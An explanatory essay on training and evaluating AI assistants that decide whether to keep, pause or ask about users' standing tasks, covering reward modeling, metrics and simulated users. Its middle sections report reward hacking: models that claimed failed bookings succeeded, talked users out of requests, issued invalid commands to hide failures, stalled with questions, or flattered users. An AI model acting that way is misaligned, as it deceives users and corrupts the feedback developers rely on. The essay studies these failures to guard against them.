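*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how a model can learn from people's judgments of answers to their own questions. It concerns when an assistant should use what it remembers about someone, which is a simpler problem than arbitration. The researchers recruited 87 people, who used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. For each chosen question, one of three AI models wrote two answers, one with access to nine relevant memories and one without. Participants said which answer they would rather receive, and the researchers kept 821 of these judgments.

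People did not generally prefer the personalized answers. When the model had ordinary instructions, they chose the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. So an assistant's correct memory of a fact about someone is a poor reason to assume that they want the assistant to use it.

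The researchers then trained a *reward model*, which predicts which answer a person will prefer. A language model studied examples of participants' choices and proposed criteria that might explain them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had twelve criteria, such as whether the memories were relevant and whether one answer was longer. They scored each pair of answers on these criteria and combined the scores:

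Probability of preferring the answer with memories = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂))

Each *x* is a score on one criterion, and each *w* is a weight learned from people's choices. The constant *b* allows for a general preference for or against memories.

For this part, the researchers used only the 291 pairs in which someone had called one answer "much better". The reward model predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data with 72.8% accuracy. Always guessing "without memories" would have been right 55.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached 58.1% when asked to judge directly and 59.6% when given the criteria. It chose the answer with memories in 67.2% of pairs, and people chose it in 45.0%. A developer who used an AI judge to label conflicts could therefore train an assistant to bring up people's past choices more often than those people would like.

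A model may not be able to do much better than 72.8% on these judgments. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, and even when they had called an answer "much better", they chose it again only 73.9% of the time. If people are equally inconsistent when asked to reconfirm a choice, a single reply is a noisy label. The reward model was still useful for recognizing easy cases, with 88.8% accuracy on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident.

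The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length. People may have liked these features, but an assistant trained to maximize this reward could score well by writing long answers with many headings. The researchers haven't yet used the model to train an assistant. They studied single replies and mostly chose pairs in which memories made a large difference, so the results don't show how people feel about personalization in general or over months of use. They also stress that predicting a user's preference isn't the same as having the user's consent.

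### A reward for arbitration

With good labels, a developer could train an assistant by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Using the relative costs from the earlier calculation, a simple reward for the briefing would be:

Reward = −(5 × wrongful stops + 1 × wrongful persistences + 0.3 × questions)

Ideally, an assistant would make few mistakes and ask few questions. But the training system can't observe whether the assistant was wrong to stop or to persist, so it has to infer this from something it can record, such as the user's answer. The assistant can influence what is recorded, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the result *reward hacking*, in which training finds responses whose high estimated reward overstates how good they are for people.

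#### Wording the question

Suppose 100 users have stopped opening their briefings, and 60 no longer want them. The assistant sends everyone another week of briefings, then asks each user whether to continue. For each user who says no, the training system counts that week as one wrongful persistence.

If the assistant asks "Keep or stop?", all 60 say stop. If it asks "Shall I keep your briefing coming, so you don't miss anything important?", suppose half of them say yes.

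| | "Keep or stop?" | "…so you don't miss anything important?" |
|---|---|---|
| Users who got an unwanted briefing | 60 | 60 |
| Wrongful persistences recorded | 60 | 30 |
| Cost of asking 100 questions | 30 | 30 |
| Reward | −90 | −60 |
| Users who will get an unwanted briefing next week | 0 | 30 |

The loaded question earns a higher reward and leaves 30 people with a briefing they don't want. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because if it tries many wordings, training will favor the ones that get more people to say yes. The same could happen with timing, since people in a hurry may agree to anything.

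The problem is that the user's answer also serves as a grade for what the assistant has already done. If the assistant had wrongly stopped a task, the incentive would reverse and favor questions such as "I've cleared away a briefing you weren't reading. All good?"

#### Avoiding the evidence

A reward based on complaints has a different weakness. If the assistant silently stopped all 100 briefings, it would wrong the 40 people who wanted them, and the correct penalty would be 200. But if only four of them noticed and complained, the recorded penalty would be 20. That is less than the penalty of 30 for asking everyone first, so the assistant would learn to stop things without asking.

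Cursor found two similar problems when it trained its coding model, Composer, on how real users responded. In one, Jackson and colleagues explain, the company originally discarded cases in which Composer gave a tool an invalid command. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. An assistant could do the same if its developer discarded unanswered reconfirmation questions, because it would be rewarded for asking doubtful users in ways they were likely to ignore.

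Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A penalty for each question discourages this, but too large a penalty would also discourage useful ones.

Ratings from users can have that effect even without an explicit penalty. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, found that people often didn't rate a clarifying question and waited to give a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. The TANGLE models were already weakest at asking useful questions, and training on such ratings could worsen that weakness.

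### What happened when companies trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave a clear early warning about training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on simulated users' positive and negative ratings. In one test, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

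The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This mostly stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Reconfirmation could go wrong in a similar way, because the question sounds considerate and the user seems to make the final decision.

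In another test, users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, such as taking drugs, but only 2% of them would reward the model for giving it. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Similarly, an assistant might learn to use loaded questions only with people who tend to agree. If this affected 2% of users and raised their rate of saying yes from 40% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point, and a developer watching the average might never notice.

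Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. But it improved the model's scores on published tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people to please them) and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real people and deliberately made some of them easy to exploit, so their results show that this kind of training can produce harmful behavior but don't measure how often it would do so in a real product.

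#### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

A milder version of the problem reached the public a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

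OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, then began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with a loaded question, since someone who agreed to keep an unwanted briefing may be annoyed by it later. It would help less with a silent stop, because people who don't notice that something is missing won't be dissatisfied.

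#### Later attempts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried to use feedback more carefully. Users of its chatbot could react to a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts were especially common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

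In live tests, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them. But its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and models with too much weight on hearts began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes lowered the scores of justified refusals, because people rarely give them hearts. This would be a serious flaw when training an assistant to keep a self-binding rule, because a user who asked it to be strict is unlikely to reward it at 10:30 p.m. for holding back their work messages.

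A more moderate version received 9.7% more hearts with a smaller loss of helpfulness, so the weight matters. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a more cautious approach. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using predicted user reactions as a direct reward and used them only as one of the scores for ranking candidate answers. They also did this partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

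Some evidence also favors learning directly from users. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a video recommender on real user feedback increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a learned reward model. The report argues that real feedback is less open to reward hacking because it reflects what users actually prefer. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that real users are less forgiving than a simulated test. In their trial, training on users' responses led to 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

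Real feedback removes one kind of error, since the model has no faulty prediction of people's reactions to exploit. But the model can still exploit the people themselves, as the booking test showed. We can't tell from watch time whether OneRec-V2 avoided that, because tempting videos increase it too. Cursor is in a better position, since programmers soon find out when code doesn't work. Someone whose assistant has dropped a medicine reminder without telling them may not find out for weeks.

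### Separating the prediction from the decision

These problems are easier to control if the developer splits the work among models. One model could learn only to estimate the probability that a user still wants something. The developer would score its estimates against users' fresh decisions, collected with a question that people wrote and the model couldn't change.

A suitable score is the average squared difference between the model's estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the user wants the briefing and 0 if they don't. Suppose 40 out of 100 similar users want it. Estimating 0.4 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.24, while estimating 0.7 gives 0.33. The model does best by reporting the true rate, and it can't improve its score by persuading users to say yes.

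Ordinary software could then check the ledger for what the user has allowed, apply the penalty for each kind of mistake, and choose whether to continue, ask or stop. The developer could change the penalty for a wrongful stop without retraining the model. Missing answers would still bias the estimates, and the quality of the labels would limit the model's accuracy.

This arrangement is less flexible, because the answer to a fixed "Keep or stop?" can't show that the briefing is too long on workdays. A developer could train a second model to write better questions, as long as its reward didn't depend on the user's immediate answer. Instead, a separate system could ask a random sample of users a neutral question two weeks later, and the model would lose reward if people who had agreed to keep the briefing now chose to stop it. Some of them would have changed their minds in the meantime, so the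 developer would need to compare them with users who were asked a plain question at the start.

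## How should the arbitration itself be tested?

After training an assistant to arbitrate, a developer needs to check whether the training worked. No existing benchmark closely matches the running cases, so the developer could build a test, starting offline with imaginary users whose wishes it has specified. It could then test the assistant with real users, but it would have to find out what they want.

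### Matched cases

An assistant that pauses an unread briefing but keeps a medicine reminder going may have weighed the two choices sensibly, or may just have reacted to the word "medicine". A developer can find out by changing one detail at a time. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) used this method, changing a single line in an assistant's memory while keeping the user's question and circumstances the same. When the line "Prefers short, simple answers" was added, the share of one model's answers that left out something critical rose from 16% to 64%. Because nothing else changed, the added line must have caused most of the increase.

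To test arbitration, the developer can first hold the user's behavior constant and vary the standing choice. Suppose a user has asked for work messages at about 10:30 p.m. on 12 of the last 20 workday evenings and is asking again tonight.

| How the rule began | Good response tonight | Good response tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Casual: the user tapped "yes" when a setup screen suggested quiet evenings | Show the messages | Offer to drop the rule |
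| Considered: the user compared several cutoff times and chose 9 p.m. | Mention the rule, then show the messages if the user still wants them | Ask whether to keep or change the rule |
| Self-binding: the user wrote, "If I ask after nine, make me wait twenty minutes unless it's urgent" | Apply the wait, unless it's urgent | Keep the rule unless the user changes it |

An assistant that responds in the same way to all three is looking only at the behavior.

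The developer can then hold the choice constant and vary the behavior. In the next set of cases, every user asked for a daily briefing in April and read it most mornings, but has not opened the last thirty-five.

| What else the user did | Good response |
|---|---|
| Used the assistant every day and dismissed each notification at once | Give notice, then pause the briefing |
| Used the assistant every day and expanded each notification to read the headlines | Continue |
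| Did not use the assistant at all | Wait until they return |
| Asked the assistant for the news every evening | Offer to send the briefing in the evening |

To test the instruction "ask me before sending email", the developer can vary how many emails the user has approved. Under the earlier calculation, the assistant would have started sending email without asking at the 65th approval, so the test should include users with 5, 64, 66 and 500 approvals. The assistant should keep asking all of them. The test also needs a user who has said, "You can email my own team without asking." Without that case, an assistant that ignored every change to its permissions would get a perfect score.

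The developer should score matched cases together. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. A model has to get both right, so it gains nothing by always or never using the preference. When eight models wrote their own answers, the best succeeded on only 18.3% of the scored pairs. The usual mistake was to apply the preference in both situations.

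The test should also let the assistant act freely instead of choosing from a list. In one *PairPref* case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the urn coffee when it was given four possible replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. An assistant might similarly pick "pause with notice" from a menu but write a notice that nobody would understand.

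The developer can't tell from some records what the user wants, but it shouldn't leave those records out of the test or pretend to know the answer. It could attach ten imaginary users to the same record, four of whom still want the briefing, and average the penalty for the assistant's action across all ten. Asking would then score best, as long as the users reply.

#### Keeping the test from giving itself away

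In a test lasting several months, a test question about the briefing in June could affect how the assistant treats the briefing in July. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, avoid this by saving a copy of the assistant's memory and the user's simulated world at each test date. They ask the test question in that copy, while the main history continues without it. Their four simulated users each go through 99 sessions, and the researchers test the assistant before and after controlled changes in what a user wants.

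Li and colleagues based these users on television characters, which created another problem, because a model might have learned in training how the characters like people to treat them. Given a character's identity, a model predicted 53.2% of their preferences correctly. After the researchers changed names and places, it predicted 46.4%, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. A developer could run a similar check by hiding the standing choice from the assistant. If the assistant still picks the right action, something else in the case reveals it.

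### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful stops | The share of still-wanted choices that the assistant ended or overrode |
| Wrongful persistence | The share of unwanted choices that it kept acting on |
| Burden of questions | How many questions it asked, and how much of users' time they took |
| Calibration | Whether users still want about 40% of the choices that the assistant rates at 40%, and so on for other ratings |
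| Unauthorized widening | How often it did more than the user had allowed, on the basis of behavior alone |

One overall accuracy figure could hide either kind of error. If 95 out of 100 users still want their medicine reminder, an assistant that never stops a reminder is right 95% of the time but wrong for all five users who no longer want one. The developer should also record whether the assistant told the user what it had done, because users can't correct a stop they don't know about.

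Counting questions doesn't fully measure the burden on users. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the interruption and the time spent answering separately. Suppose the 0.3 penalty for a question consisted of 0.2 for the interruption and 0.1 for the answer. If users answered only half of 1,000 questions, the total penalty would be 250, not 300. Writing rules in advance also takes time. In Yan's simulation, people who had written standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who approved every action. But they did not reliably spend less time in total once Yan included rule-writing time.

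Unauthorized widening should have its own score, so that an assistant can't make up for sending a forbidden email by handling briefings well. TANGLE (Yang et al.) similarly labels the answers to 62 high-risk medical and authorization cases as safe, partly safe or unsafe, and reports these labels separately from the main score.

The developer needs to check the assistant's actions as well as its permission settings. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. A test case could have the user refuse to let the assistant send an email, then check whether it puts the same text in a calendar invitation.

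Even a perfect score on this measure leaves some doubt. An assistant that would widen a permission in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without doing it.

### A thousand dormant tasks

The developer can compare whole policies by adding up the penalties for each policy's mistakes and questions. Suppose 1,000 users each have a scheduled task they no longer open, and 400 of them still want it. As before, the penalty is 5 for a wrongful stop, 1 for a wrongful persistence and 0.3 for a question. Pausing a task the user still wants has a penalty of only 1, because they can restart it with one tap.

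| Policy | Cost of mistakes | Cost of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue every task | 600 × 1 = 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Stop every task | 400 × 5 = 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Ask everyone, and everyone replies | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Ask everyone, half reply, continue the rest | 300 × 1 = 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Ask everyone, half reply, pause the rest | 200 × 1 = 200 | 300 | 500 |

Stopping everything makes fewer mistakes than continuing everything (400 compared with 600) but costs more than three times as much. So a developer that chose between them by counting mistakes would pick the more expensive policy.

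If half of users don't reply and their tasks continue, asking doesn't lower the total. The questions prevent 300 wrongful persistences, which subtracts 300, but asking them adds 300. Pausing the tasks of users who don't reply lowers the total to 500.

The last two rows assume that people who ignore the question are as likely to want their tasks as people who answer. If 300 of the 500 who don't reply want their tasks, continuing all 500 tasks brings the total to 500 and pausing them brings it to 600, so the better fallback changes.

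The low cost of a pause also depends on users noticing it. An unnoticed pause has the same effect as a stop and costs 5. If more than one in eight of the wanted tasks stay off for this reason, pausing the tasks of people who don't reply costs more than continuing them. If nearly everyone would notice, the assistant could pause all 1,000 tasks without asking first, for a total cost of 400 plus the cost of the attention the notices take.

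An assistant that can distinguish the tasks users are likely to want from those they aren't can do better than any of these policies. Suppose it correctly identifies 500 tasks that only 4% of users want and 500 that 76% want. If it stops the first 500, it wrongly stops 20 tasks, for a penalty of 100. If it continues the others, it wrongly continues 120, for a penalty of 120. The total is 220, without asking any questions. An assistant that rated every task at 40% would be just as well calibrated but couldn't choose which tasks to stop. The developer should therefore report the total penalty alongside calibration.

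### Testing with real users

The developer doesn't know how many real users still want their dormant tasks, so it has to ask some of those users. It should choose them at random, as when collecting training data, and include some whose tasks look healthy.

People who don't reply can make the result almost useless. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users with dormant tasks whether they want to keep them. Half reply, and 200 of those say yes. Depending on what the other 500 want, the share of all 1,000 who want to keep their task could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Asking 100,000 people wouldn't narrow that range if half still ignored the question. It would be better to pick 100 of the 500 at random and try much harder to get an answer, perhaps by offering a small payment. If 60 of those 100 want the task, the best estimate for all 1,000 users is 50%, and the assistant should continue the tasks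 of people who don't reply.

Some wrongful stops come to light when users restore a paused task, but others go unnoticed. The developer could estimate how many users miss by showing a random half of them a more prominent notice. If 20% restore the task after the ordinary notice and 30% after the prominent one, then about one user in ten would probably have restored the task but missed the ordinary notice.

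A survey can find regret that users don't act on, as long as the question is specific. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, platforms agreed that most ranking changes had too little effect on overall satisfaction to detect reliably. One Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being six months after a major change to its ranking. Asking "Are you satisfied with your assistant?" would probably reveal just as little about paused briefings. The developer could instead ask, "We paused your news briefing last week. Would you rather we had kept sending it?"

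#### Why the test should run for a long time

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch. Many also withhold new features from a randomly chosen group of users for 6 to 12 months to measure longer-term effects. Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments in which the early and late results pointed in opposite directions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
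|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures, such as those against clickbait, from a random group's ranking | After one month, people were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group |

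If the companies had relied on the early results, Facebook would have kept the clickbait and YouTube the trashy videos. People may gradually tire of poor content or lose trust in a platform that shows it, but the published results don't establish the cause. The results also measure activity, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what people want. Even so, they are a good reason not to judge a policy by its first few weeks.

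An assistant that pauses tasks aggressively could also look good at first. The number of notifications would fall immediately, while the harm from a missing flood warning might not appear until the next flood. Reconfirmation could annoy users at first and benefit them later. The comparison group should therefore keep the old policy for at least a year.

The developer should assign whole users to each policy, not individual tasks. Someone who discovers that the assistant has dropped one reminder may stop trusting it with the others, and a test that split each person's tasks between policies would miss this. The developer shouldn't randomly stop any task if stopping it could hurt someone, as with a medicine reminder, and can learn enough about those tasks by asking users.

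### When asking changes the result

A question can revive interest in something the user had forgotten. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) found that surveying people in three health experiments increased their use of water treatment products and their take-up of medical insurance. In two studies of small loans, being surveyed had no effect on borrowing. They suggest that limited attention may explain why surveys affect some choices and not others.

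A user who starts reading the briefing again after the assistant asks about it may therefore have wanted it all along, or may want it only because the assistant brought it up. Their answer helps the assistant decide what to do next, but it is weak evidence of whether they wanted the previous five weeks of briefings. To measure the effect of asking, the developer can have the assistant not ask a random group of similar users, then compare how often each group later opens or cancels the briefing.

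A fresh answer can also be impulsive. In Yan's simulation, people who had written standing rules still approved most requests that went beyond the agent's assigned tasks. About 90% of the unassigned actions that went ahead in that group would count as successes if a developer treated each approval as proof of what the person wanted.

The developer could ask some users the same question again a few days later, at a quiet time, and see whether their answers change. For the late-message rule, that means asking in the morning. Until then, the assistant has to obey the first answer, even if the developer waits for the second before scoring the case.

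### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Language models can play thousands of users cheaply, but recent comparisons with real people have found large differences. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-service agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one model and 75.9% with another. A measured difference between two assistants could therefore come entirely from the simulated users.

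Seshadri and colleagues also tested 18 of the tasks with people in place of the simulated customers. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains some of these gaps, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English (39.4% compared with 50.6%), and the simulation predicted its results with them less accurately.

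*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and rarely lost patience. Models with greater general ability were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more human, its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

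Such cooperative users would make reconfirmation look better than it is, because the benefit of asking about the 1,000 dormant tasks depended heavily on how many users replied.

Simulators may be even worse at ignoring things, which is the behavior that a test of dormant tasks depends on. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, used three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Real users responded positively, for example with a like or a purchase, less than 10% of the time, and the simulators overestimated engagement by 40–60%. The simulated users were also too similar to one another. Differences between real users were more than three times as large as the variation in each user's own behavior, but the two were much closer in the simulations. Such a simulated population could easily lack a user who reads every headline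 but never opens anything.

A developer could avoid part of this problem by taking the periods of silence from real records, with users' permission, and having a model write only the conversations. The developer should still check the simulation against real users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a review of recommender systems that act as agents, distinguishes between a simulator that helps improve a system and one that behaves like real users. It recommends comparing simulations with live experiments, among other checks. For example, if 20% of real users restore a paused briefing, about 20% of simulated users should too.

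Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of the agents holds. That would work for most of the matched cases. But study participants are likely to answer the assistant's questions because they are paid to take part, so only a field test can show how many users would ignore those questions.
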